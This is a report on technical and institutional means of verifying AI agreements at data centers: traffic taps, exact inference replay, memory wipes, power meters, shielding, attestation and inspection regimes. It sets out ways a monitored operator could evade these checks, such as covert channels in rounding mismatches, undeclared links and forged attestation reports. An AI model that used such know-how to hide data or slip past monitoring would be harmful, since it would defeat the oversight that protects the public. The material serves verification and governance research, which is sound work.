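In Cankaya's overview, confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even when encrypted. Every data center would then need its own evaluation room, and each room is another place where secrets could leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send them its most sensitive data.

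The room must be guarded far more strictly than a whole data center, because the verifier's computers work directly on the prover's weights and customer data there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. This is practical because the room may need only three racks. Before a result reaches the verifier, the prover's equipment converts it from light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at a time the prover chooses. This removes any message hidden in the light or the timing. The verifier gets its own copy through a splitter and can check that the prover hasn't altered the result.

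The computers in the room also have to be fast enough to run a large model, and fast AI chips are too complex for either side to trust fully. Each party would therefore control the fast machines through a small, simple computer that it trusts. The simple computer passes on the model and the customer's request but withholds the answer the prover reported, so a compromised AI chip can't fake a match.

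A verifier's machine could still leak one bit at a time through deliberate faults, since a missing result is also a signal. The parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before suspecting an attack.

The main alternative to such a room is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain output without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow to cover all of a site's work but may be fast enough for random samples. At this speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, that would show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance. The proofs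 don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, which is one reason Cankaya keeps them as a fallback.

### Getting the same answer twice

Re-execution is convincing only if repeating an honest computation gives the same result. AI chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order may depend on the batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together. A tiny difference can change which word the model outputs, and this changes the rest of the answer.

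If an auditor tolerates small mismatches, information can be hidden in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. For a fully busy site with 200,000 GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte in under three days. This is by far the largest remaining leak in their gateway.

Most of the variation is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on rented Nvidia GPUs and got results that were identical to the last bit, even on separate cards of the same type, as long as certain conditions stayed the same. The exceptions came from software that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, a method that has become rare in programs that run trained models.

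To get repeatable results, an operator would have to log the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work is divided among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. An earlier method, which used specially written software, reduced the chips' output by about 20 percent.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on ordinary processors, so a verifier doesn't have to own or trust the prover's type of chip. In tests on a small, 4-billion-parameter model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values compared in one part of the network. For another part, it matched four types of Nvidia GPU exactly.

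The verifier can keep the workload small by sampling. Re-running 3,200 requests a day gives a 96 percent chance of catching a prover that misreports one record in a thousand. For requests of typical length, the arithmetic would occupy about three server processors, and the overhead of imitating a GPU would raise that to 30 or more. The number of processors depends on the size of the model and the sample, but not on how many requests the site handles.

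These results cover inference but not training, which more often involves adding numbers in the order they arrive, although developers can use alternatives that avoid this. The imitation program also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most leading models. Several of these models did give identical results when Cankaya reran them on real GPUs. Apart from that gap in the program, exact replay is the best-tested part of the scheme, and it makes monitoring a commercial chatbot service look feasible.

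### What the links leave out

The gateway makes it hard to get results out secretly, but it doesn't stop the computation. A prover could run a forbidden experiment and leave the results in the building, or send out only a brief conclusion. Cankaya and colleagues think that blocking every bit is probably futile, and estimate that one of the remaining channels could carry about a kilobit a day. That is too slow to steal model weights but enough to report whether an experiment worked.

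This limitation is most serious for a laboratory that follows the SL5 draft and has automated much of its research. Its models can read one another's results inside the weight enclave, so little has to cross the boundary. With an egress cap of 250 kilobits per second, a year of outgoing traffic would fit on a one-terabyte drive. A verifier who recorded all of it could still know very little about the research.

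Incoming traffic is also hard to control. Users can type whatever they like, so the gateway can't normalize a prompt the way it normalizes a header. An ordinary-looking request may contain a hidden instruction. The gateway could rewrite prompts while keeping their meaning, but this might make the answers worse. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

Even when replay succeeds, Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might have presented results it never computed in the claimed way, or exaggerated how much computing its declared jobs took and used the difference for something else. For training, they suggest that the verifier re-run randomly chosen segments between saved versions of the model. The prover would also have to use random starting values and a random order of training data, which makes it harder to construct a false history. Researchers have tested these defenses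 only in limited experiments. A fixed random order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training.

Taps on known data centers reveal nothing about a site the prover hasn't declared, so they would miss forbidden training there. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task that calls for intelligence work, whistleblowers and tracing chips from the factory.

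### Taps between the racks

If traffic at the boundary reveals too little, the verifier can monitor links further inside. Links between racks carry a computation's intermediate values, and links to storage show when the machines load a model or save a new version. Both give much more direct evidence of training than boundary traffic does.

The optical links between chips carry much more traffic than the storage links. The prover couldn't store all the traffic between chips, so the verifier would have to rely on random samples. Cankaya estimates that taps would cost 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the data center's total cost for the storage links and 0.2 to 1.5 percent for the links between chips. A splitter also takes some of the light, and engineers don't yet know whether enough would remain for the fastest links to work reliably.

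Copper cables are a bigger obstacle, because a passive splitter doesn't work on them. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks use copper internally. To make it possible to tap, a manufacturer would have to modify its switches or signal boosters, and production would be at least a year away. Google links more than 9,000 chips in its largest groups, and Cankaya notes that a developer could complete a frontier training run within one such group without any data crossing a tap between groups. Since manufacturers are linking more chips by copper in each generation, optical taps will probably reveal less about new data centers than about old ones.

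Another option is to restrict the internal links instead of recording them. A bandwidth limit like the one Lucid Computing modeled could rule out large training runs without exposing any data, but it wouldn't reveal which finished model the chips were running or for whom.

### Wiping the memory

Any hidden job has to store its weights and data somewhere. In a memory wipe, the verifier has the prover fill the machines' memory with specified numbers, then asks for the contents of random locations. A prover that has kept space for something else won't have all the numbers. The wipe has to cover all connected machines at once, since the prover could otherwise move the hidden data between them.

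Sending enough numbers to fill a rack's memory would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a method in which the machines calculate the numbers themselves from a short starting value. The prover might then discard some numbers and recalculate them on request, so the method uses only numbers that take a long time to recalculate. Each number required at least 65,536 hashes, and Amodo's processor could compute 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for a reply, so a prover that had discarded a number would answer too late. The margin is narrow, but the verifier could probably set a shorter deadline because signals inside a data center take microseconds.

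Amodo first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, along with an attached drive. It then measured the speed on a server with Nvidia's H200 and used the results to estimate the time for a GB200 tray, a unit of a current rack. Wiping the tray would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. Disks add so much time because they can be far slower than advertised. One drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte.

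A 43-minute wipe once a month would take up about 0.1 percent of a site's computing time, but a 24-hour wipe would take up more than 3 percent. An operator might accept the shorter wipe but object to the longer one, so it would help to keep storage separate from the computing machines. Amodo expects less than one gibibyte per system to remain unwiped, which is too little for a leading model's weights but plenty for code or encryption keys.

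A wipe shows only that the memory was clean at one moment. The prover could load the forbidden data again an hour later, unless taps also record what enters the machines.

### Measuring the electricity

A meter on the power supply could reveal work that produces no outside traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements on an Nvidia H200 that ran training, inference and other jobs, including training hidden inside declared inference. The measurements come from one type of GPU, so they don't show how well the approach would work across a whole data center or against an operator that adapts to it.

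*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains why a power meter isn't enough. The verifier reads only the total power, while the prover controls the workload, the number formats, the clock speeds and what the machine does when idle. The meter also can't confirm that the declared job ran.

Replay and power measurement are therefore complementary. Replay can check a declared job but can't account for the rest of the chips' time, while a power meter can show that the chips were busier than the declared jobs explain. Baker and colleagues propose the same combination, in which the verifier adds up the declared computing and compares it with what the sensors suggest.

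### Working parts and paper designs

No one has yet demonstrated the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues call their gateway conceptual, and their software simulation of it handled 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center is about 2,500 times faster.

Several components have a longer record in other settings. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, and researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into a device that cleans up headers and timing at high speed. In both cases, a single trusted owner controls the device. A version that serves two rivals, each of which may try to corrupt it, has been proposed but not built.

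| Part | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Taps that copy traffic | Commercial use | Testing by skilled attackers in an AI data center |
| Gateway for two rivals | Design and slow simulation | A hardware prototype |
| Exact replay of inference | Tests on several types of Nvidia GPU | Training and other makers' chips |
| Evaluation room | Design only | A secure way to install, power and operate it |
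| Taps between racks | Cost estimates and technical assessments | Tests on the fastest optical links; a way to tap copper |
| Memory wipes | A small demonstration and server tests | A wipe of many connected machines |
| Power measurement | Tests on one type of GPU | Tests in a full data center |

Cankaya recommends starting with a small, inference-only prototype, which engineers could build from parts already on sale. Cankaya roughly estimates that even without taps between the racks, a prover could secretly send out only about 100 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take some 2,500 years. The estimate holds only if exact replay prevents the prover from hiding data in the models' answers. It also depends on what else crosses the boundary, such as maintenance traffic and file transfers, which Cankaya considers the most important unknown for taps at the edge. An operator could measure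 this mix of traffic on its own links today, without a treaty or a rival's consent.

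## What must still be done on site?

Monitoring a rival's data center through its cables requires equipment that records the traffic reliably, and that equipment sits in a building the rival controls. Cankaya therefore treats physical security as a prerequisite. Guards and inspectors have to make sure that every tap is on the right cable and that nobody changes the wiring, but they don't need to examine the circuits inside the chips.

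Most other plans rely on visits too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six allow challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects a violation. Five include tamper-proof cameras, and only four include checks built into the chips.

### What to watch, what to sample and what never to trust

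Cankaya wants constant monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cabling of the verifier's taps and sensors, and everyone who enters or leaves, including which devices they touch inside. Sensors also check for radio signals and sound that the servers shouldn't produce. The verifier installs these sensors, but they send it only an alarm, because a full recording could reveal what the servers are doing.

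Other equipment needs only occasional checks on random samples. Inspectors look at seals, find out who made a device, and examine the optical splitters and one-way links that control which party sees which data. Both sides test the sensors. Cankaya suggests making the optical parts easy to unplug, so an inspector can pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory while a spare keeps the link running.

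Some hardware and software can't be trusted even after inspection. Each party distrusts any chip that its own country didn't make and assemble, and any software that it neither wrote nor can verify mathematically. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, in a way that inspectors would probably miss even with an electron microscope. The design therefore relies as much as possible on glass fibers, doors and walls, which people from both sides can examine.

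The inspectors are also a risk, because a data center's owner has to assume that some of them work for an intelligence service. Cankaya therefore proposes teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another. The owner could also build a copy of the monitoring system and practice defeating it in secret. But at the real site, the owner would have to defeat every layer at once and keep producing plausible hashes, because the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped.

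Cankaya hasn't worked out how to install the taps securely, how to power them, or where the verifier should be. One option is a small office next to the data center or inside it, which would make the scheme much less remote than described.

### The other ways out

If a data center has 20 declared links, a verifier could tap all of them and find that every audited job matches its hash. Those results would be correct, but the conclusion that the site follows the rules could still be wrong if the building has another link that nobody declared.

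More audits wouldn't reveal the undeclared link, because the verifier samples only recorded traffic and the link isn't in the records. The statistical case for random checks holds only if the records are complete. To establish that, someone has to search the building for cables, radios and drives that shouldn't be there, and keep new ones out afterwards.

MIRI's study of May 2026 asks whether a verifier could close off these other routes in an existing data center at a reasonable price. It sets a modest goal of limiting undetected leakage to a few kilobits per second, since stopping every bit would cost far more. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, would take years to move:

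70 billion × 8 bits = 560 billion bits

560 billion bits / 5,000 bits per second = 112 million seconds, or about 3.5 years

Such a channel is also too slow to link machines that train a model together. But at 17 bits per token it could carry about 25 million tokens a day, so the speed limit, like an egress cap, is much better at keeping a model's weights from leaving the site than its answers. The limit suits an agreement that restricts large training runs better than one that bans particular uses of a finished model.

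### Enclosures, filters, noise and surprise visits

The MIRI study relies on a basic law of communication, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. It gives the highest rate *C* at which anyone can send data through a channel:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*B* is the width of the frequency band, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. A defender can weaken the signal, add noise, or do both. To limit a one-gigahertz band to one kilobit per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, a difference of 62 decibels. If the two start out equal and an enclosure weakens the signal by 40 decibels, the noise generators must supply the other 22.

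This is why MIRI can accept a cheaper enclosure than the SL5 draft, which wants 100 decibels from the shielding of each rack. The example design surrounds a group of eight Nvidia racks with several defenses:

- A sheet-metal enclosure blocks radio signals and sound, and cables, pipes and air pass through bent ducts.
- Filters on the power lines remove unwanted signals, while grounding, air gaps and vibration-damping mounts deal with pipes and floors.
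- Noise generators inside the enclosure drown out what remains. The verifier's sensors know the noise pattern and can subtract it, or the generators can pause briefly so that the sensors can listen.
- Converters under the verifier's control retransmit the data on the optical links, so that only the data itself gets through.
- Inspectors arrive unannounced to measure leakage, look for parts with no legitimate purpose, and open some of the servers.

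Guards, fences and cameras protect all of this equipment, because an operator could otherwise defeat it by secretly removing a filter or unplugging a sensor. The verifier can also make its devices hard to alter secretly. For example, it could cast a filter's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and record the particles' pattern, which nobody could reproduce after cutting the resin open.

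MIRI estimates that the parts cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the computers. A site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 174 such groups, so its parts would cost $6 million to $26 million. The range is wide because power filters are one of the largest expenses, and manufacturers now build them to order, mostly by hand.

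The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which could easily cost more than the parts. The most thorough inspection involves taking a rack apart completely, which may destroy it. Doing this to ten racks could cost $40 million, more than the defenses for the whole site. If 5 percent of the racks contained a hidden device, a random sample of ten would include at least one affected rack only 40 percent of the time. MIRI suggests destroying mainly cheap components that would make good hiding places, and checking most of the racks only from the outside.

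The study was a three-week literature review. Nobody built the enclosure or tried to get data out of it, and Cankaya wrote both the study and the monitoring plan that depends on it. Finding out whether the layers would stop a state would require the prototype and hostile testing that MIRI recommends. MIRI isn't sure whether destructive inspections would favor the inspectors or the party hiding something.

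### Confidential computing instead of guards

Confidential computing, which already runs in commercial clouds, is the main candidate for replacing guards. The processor encrypts a customer's memory with keys that the operator's system software never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to its GPUs by encrypting the links between processor and GPU and among GPUs. The customer checks a signed report from the processor and another from the GPU before sending anything secret. If everything works as designed, the operator's administrators can't read the model's weights, the prompts or the answers.

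These reports, a form of remote attestation, identify the chips and their software. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that they don't show where the chips are or who has access to them. A server in a guarded hall and an identical one on a spy agency's workbench can produce equally valid reports.

Vendors exclude physical attacks from their guarantees partly because they deliberately traded physical protection for speed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that designers of server chips gave up resistance to physical attack so that confidential computing would run with very little loss of speed. They expected the cloud provider's locked building to provide that protection instead. Commercial confidential computing therefore relies on the chipmaker to protect against hostile software and on the cloud provider to prevent physical attacks.

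In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could break these protections on current processors and forge the signed reports. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work didn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. In separate guidance, Intel says that anyone who relies on a machine should understand how its owner physically protects it.

The weakness also matters for AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that some of the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, including memory isolation, depend on the confidential computing features of the ordinary processor next to them. They want future accelerators to enforce this isolation themselves and to resist tampering wherever data are unencrypted.

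An ordinary customer can reasonably rely on the cloud provider's guards, but this is not reasonable between rival states, because the party under suspicion controls the guards.

### Tying a report to a building

Several recent schemes try to add the missing information about who holds the machine. In an Intel scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, the data center company records an identity number that each machine generates at installation and signs a statement that it owns the machine. Later reports from the machine carry the same number, so a remote customer can match them to the statement. Intel engineers were still drafting the format for these statements in July 2026 (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*).

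Google already offers a simpler check for its own cloud. It keeps a public register of its machines, where a customer can look up the number from a report to see whether the machine is Google's. Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research and development company, has added the check to its verification software, and Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* gives customers the steps.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter method. A separate security chip in the server signs its own record of what the machine loaded, and the customer checks that this record matches the processor's report. The check would fail if someone combined a report from a machine in their own laboratory with one from a real cloud server. The method worked on Google's servers with little loss of speed.

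Each of these schemes establishes who owns a machine, and the customer infers from this that the machine is physically protected. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could take an approved machine out of the building, and it would keep passing the checks until its endorsement expired or the operator updated its records. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues assume that a cloud company has more to lose in reputation than it could gain from an attack. A state that wants a rival's best model may not care about the cloud company's reputation, and it may be able to order the company to cooperate.

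An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, has people confirm which provider controls a given machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the alliance plans to add automated checks and continuous monitoring, but only the manual checks are in operation so far. Checking machines one by one would be slow in a data center with thousands of servers.

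In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of IAPS proposes a way to make physical protection checkable. It would extend attestation to a whole data center and combine it with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could view. An owner could then show regulators at any moment that the site met its security requirements. Aarne says this needs further research and, above all, precise standards, since governments can't require or negotiate over something nobody has defined. People would still have to install and check the cameras, so the proposal would reduce site visits but not eliminate them.

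### Chips that protect themselves

Some researchers hope to move the guarded boundary from the building to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. The second processor would enforce rules that the chip's owner, or a group of states acting together, could update. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secrets inside, including the key used to sign reports. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

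If such chips could withstand attack by a state, location would matter much less. A host government that seized the hardware could neither extract the weights nor forge reports. The undeclared twenty-first link would also lose most of its value, because the second processor checks data before they reach any cable. An exporting state could sell chips more freely, and a laboratory could rent space in countries it would now avoid.

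Engineers would first have to build the enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points to existing devices that protect encryption keys with such an enclosure, but these would need changes to suit the size and heat output of AI accelerators. A rack of 72 GPUs produces more than 100 kilowatts of heat, and the sealed enclosure has to let all of it out without leaving a gap for a probe.

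The enclosure could surround anything from a single chip to a whole rack. A larger one also protects the connections between chips, but hardware in big data centers fails daily, and technicians would have to open a sealed rack for every repair inside it. If each chip had its own enclosure, a technician could replace a faulty unit without opening an enclosure, but the links between units would then need encryption.

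O'Gara and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of tamper detection that can trigger one another, and pairing components so that they won't work if someone swaps one. They also think the short life of AI chips helps. If operators replace their chips every two or three years, an attack that takes years to develop may come too late, provided the next generation has a different design.

Both sides of a treaty would also have to believe that the second processor has no hidden flaw, whoever manufactured it. Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to a chip that both rivals would trust, and doubts that complete protection against tampering by a highly capable state will be available soon, if it is possible at all. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* likewise expects hardware that needs no trusted host to be years away. Thiergart and colleagues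 write that a company can influence a chip's design only by approaching chipmakers while they are still planning it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more hopeful about one version, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so even an excellent new chip would leave millions of unprotected ones in use for years. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and setting up cameras as soon as governments agreed to let them in.

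If a chip destroys its own secrets when someone tampers with it, a saboteur can disable it just by tampering. That suits an exporting state, which would rather have a smuggled chip disabled than used, but it could be very expensive for the owner of a large cluster. The host could still cut off the power or keep control of the building in a dispute.

Partial protection would be useful well before chips can replace guards. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar, because a safe only has to hold until someone responds. Similarly, an enclosure that takes a skilled attacker several hours to open would let a small team of guards protect many servers, and a brief lapse by the guards would do less damage.

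### Cameras and seals in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have combined visits with remote equipment for decades. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the IAEA's methods as accounting for nuclear material, inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera shows who has come near it. At many sites, this equipment sends encrypted data to the agency, so inspectors don't have to travel just to confirm that nothing has moved. They still visit to install and service the equipment, measure the material and investigate anything unusual.

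*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers physical inspections of AI data centers ready for use now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. Cameras and seals could cover the site between visits. For example, 30 inspectors living next to a data center would provide about 11,000 days of work a year. If cameras and seals allowed a team of five to come for one week a month instead, the total would fall to 420 days, a 96 percent reduction. That figure excludes the people who review the recordings and guard the building, and the visiting team would often arrive too late to stop an intruder.

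A state can also end remote monitoring at any time. In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later. The monitoring equipment worked, since the world knew at once that something was wrong, but detecting a violation doesn't make other governments act on it. North Korea also broke the rules openly, unlike a covert adversary.

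Iran withdrew its cooperation in stages. From February 2021, it withheld recordings from some IAEA cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made, and restarting cameras can't show what happened while they were off.

After a gap in the monitoring of an AI data center, inspectors could count the chips again and have each one sign a fresh challenge. But a few weeks without taps would give the operator time to train a model or copy one onto a drive, and inspecting the chips later wouldn't reveal where the copy had gone. An agreement therefore needs rules for what happens after a gap, such as requiring a full search of the building and a memory wipe.

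### Iraq's hidden program and the missile factory gates

Iraq shows the limits of careful monitoring at declared places. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons program in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings. In 1997, the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and more information.

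In an AI agreement, an undeclared server hall could likewise stand next to a declared one. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably spot data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to become the weakest part of an agreement as the number of chips needed for dangerous work falls. Epoch AI's public survey has located buildings that hold about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Inspectors would therefore need the right to enter other buildings when they have grounds for suspicion, as the Additional Protocol allows.

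Missile treaties provide a precedent for stationing inspectors permanently on site. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, part of which closely resembled part of a banned one. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors stayed at the factory's gates to check what came out, and Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors at each site. They could measure large vehicles and look inside some missile containers, but they had no general right to walk through the factories.

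The arrangement protected the factory's secrets because the inspectors needed to see only what passed through the gates. It would suit AI hardware fairly well, since a rack is far too heavy for a person to carry and a team at the loading dock could record every one that arrived or left.

Gate inspections would work much less well for data than for missiles leaving a factory, because model weights can leave through a cable or in someone's pocket. A gate team at a data center would need to search people as well as trucks, and would still depend on the taps, filters and sensors inside.

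### Which tasks need a visit

| Task | Where the verifier can do it | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a large data center | Remotely | Satellite images; small sites may escape notice |
| Trace chips through sales records | Remotely | Honest papers |
| Check a chip's location, identity and software | Remotely | A signing key that nobody has extracted |
| Record hashes of traffic | Remotely, after installation on site | Taps on every link, and no other way out |
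| Watch doors, halls and racks | Remotely, after installation on site | Genuine cameras that inspectors maintain |
| Detect stray signals and unexplained power use | Remotely, after installation on site | Sensors and meters that nobody can bypass |
| Re-run a sample of declared jobs | Remotely, after installation on site | A guarded evaluation room |
| Search for undeclared cables, radios and drives | On site only | Access to the whole building |
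| Control what people carry and touch, and stop intruders | On site only | Guards whom both sides accept |
| Test taps, filters, sensors and seals | On site only | Surprise visits and random choice |
| Open servers or remove parts for a laboratory | On site only | The owner's consent and spare parts |
| Investigate an alarm or a gap in the records | On site only | Fast entry, before anyone can remove the evidence |

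## Which arrangements would make a foreign or rival site acceptable?

Inspectors can search a building, open servers or follow up an alarm only if someone has agreed beforehand to let them in. The terms for a site in another country therefore need to cover everything from choosing the land to removing the last chip. These terms depend on who controls the building. A friendly state may host chips exported by another country or models owned by a foreign company. Rival states would each keep their own data centers and let the other side check them.

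US law has a useful test for such terms. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, may make agreements with companies only if the agreements are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by someone whose team negotiated such agreements, applies the test to an accord that President Trump signed with six leading AI companies. The accord fails because it describes what the companies believe they "should" do. A host's promise to cooperate with inspectors would fail for the same reason, but a promise to admit a named team within 24 hours would pass because it is easy to tell whether the host keeps it.

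### A friendly host

The exporting government has the most influence before the chips leave. In March 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules that would have set conditions at that stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through a simplified process, and larger ones would have needed approval in advance. Buyers of 200,000 or more would have had to invest in American data centers and perhaps accept on-site inspections and give security assurances. The November rule took a different approach, and current license terms include little about buildings.

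A site that only holds exported chips needs a known location, an accurate customer list and access for auditors. If it also runs a leading company's model, it needs the walls, staff and separate power supply of a controlled site. The two governments would agree by treaty on how to handle legal orders, access and compensation, and the lease would give the company control of the building.

Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security officer approves the building. An exporting government would want an independent auditor to do this, starting with the plans. The auditor would return each time work is about to be hidden: before concrete covers the conduits, before panels close the walls, and before the racks arrive. The exporter could enforce the auditor's findings without a lawsuit by shipping the chips in batches and releasing each batch only after the site passes an inspection. But at the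 Carnegie Endowment's rate for lost time, a month's delay costs a one-gigawatt site more than $400 million. The contract should therefore give the auditor only a few days for each inspection and let work continue elsewhere on the site.

To monitor the site, the chipmaker would then set up attestation, the exporting government would place timing servers nearby, and the model's owner would install cameras and an egress cap in its own data halls.

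Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS has records of how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not of how many are in a building today. The operator should therefore routinely report its current inventory by serial number and how much computing each customer gets. An auditor can compare the computing figures with contracts and machine logs, a check that Avellar and Grunewald call a compute provisioning audit and rate as medium in effectiveness. To protect trade secrets, the auditor could see the full customer list and pass on only the doubtful cases.

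Before a visit, the company would hand over its license, inventory, rack map, delivery logs and the names of the staff who would guide the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald would let BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor do most checks, but no system for accrediting auditors exists yet. It would need to deal with conflicts of interest, since suppliers' salespeople have inspected their own customers. BIS could choose the auditor and make the company pay.

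If a chip stops responding, the operator would have a day to explain, and the auditor would then ask for a guided video tour. A visit would follow within a week if doubts remained. Meanwhile, the exporter would withhold new chips and spare parts but would not disable machines already running, so that a cut cable doesn't shut down a hospital's software.

When the agreement ends, the owner wipes its weights, and then the chips leave the country or go through a shredder while the auditor watches. A notice period of about a year would give the host's agencies time to move their work.

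| Stage | Who acts | What the host gives up | What the exporter or model owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site conditions | Both governments; the owner for its halls | Some legal power over the site | Freedom to cut off supply at will |
| Plans and construction | Accredited auditor | Secrecy of its drawings | Time, if work has to stop |
| Monitors | Chipmaker, exporting government, model owner | Secrecy about where the chips are | Secrecy about how the monitors work |
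| Routine data | Operator reports, auditor samples | Some commercial privacy | A direct view of every customer |
| Inspections | Auditor; BIS in serious cases | The right to refuse entry | Control over who inspects |
| Alarm or lost signal | Operator, then auditor, then BIS | New deliveries, for a while | Immediate shutdown |
| Exit | Owner removes, auditor watches | The computing | Its investment in the building |

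The host's best argument against this package is that it would pay for land and power while another government could still cut off its supply. Tom's Hardware makes the related point that the March proposal would have given loyal customers a reason to look for other suppliers. The exporter could respond by agreeing to a short list of grounds for stopping deliveries, a neutral arbitrator and a guaranteed wind-down period. These terms would lower the risk, but a later president could still break the agreement.

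The owner of a model has a simpler worry, which is that soldiers could seize the building within an hour. If the owner keeps the decryption keys abroad, a server that loses power will hold only encrypted files. But a host that seizes running machines could still attack their memory, so the package of arrangements suits an older model much better than the newest one.

Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* proposes building verification into the hardware, which would replace much of the auditor's routine work.

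### Where a rival's data center may stand

Scher and Thiergart rely on physical access wherever verification technology isn't ready. Rivals could give each other that access if AI chips were kept in separate buildings from other computing and outside sensitive military sites.

Ordinary servers in the next hall could store forbidden data or help with a hidden job. Their traffic would also pass through the same taps, so the verifier would have to account for all of it. If those servers handled work for a bank or a tax office, the owner would have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors away from them.

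Being on a military base gives a data center's owner an even better reason to refuse entry, because inspectors might see aircraft, radar or the guards' routines on their way to the server hall. Yet a state will want its most valuable data center guarded by soldiers, and the US government has offered companies land on air bases. The security that protects the weights from theft would also shield the owner from inspection.

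A compromise would be a separate compound near a base, with its own road, gate and power line. Soldiers could guard it from outside, and inspectors would never cross the base, but the data center would still be close to a wartime target. If chips are already on a base, the owner could move them or switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten's control system includes switching chips off, with monitors that keep confirming they stay off.

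The siting rule also closes a loophole, since a state that wanted to train a forbidden model would do it in a military data center if those were exempt.

### Two rivals under one agreement

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sketches an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and let the other monitor it. This would be less demanding than a limit on AI because development could continue, but neither side would be taken by surprise. National law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and, if something looked wrong, ask for managed access, meaning a visit with agreed limits.

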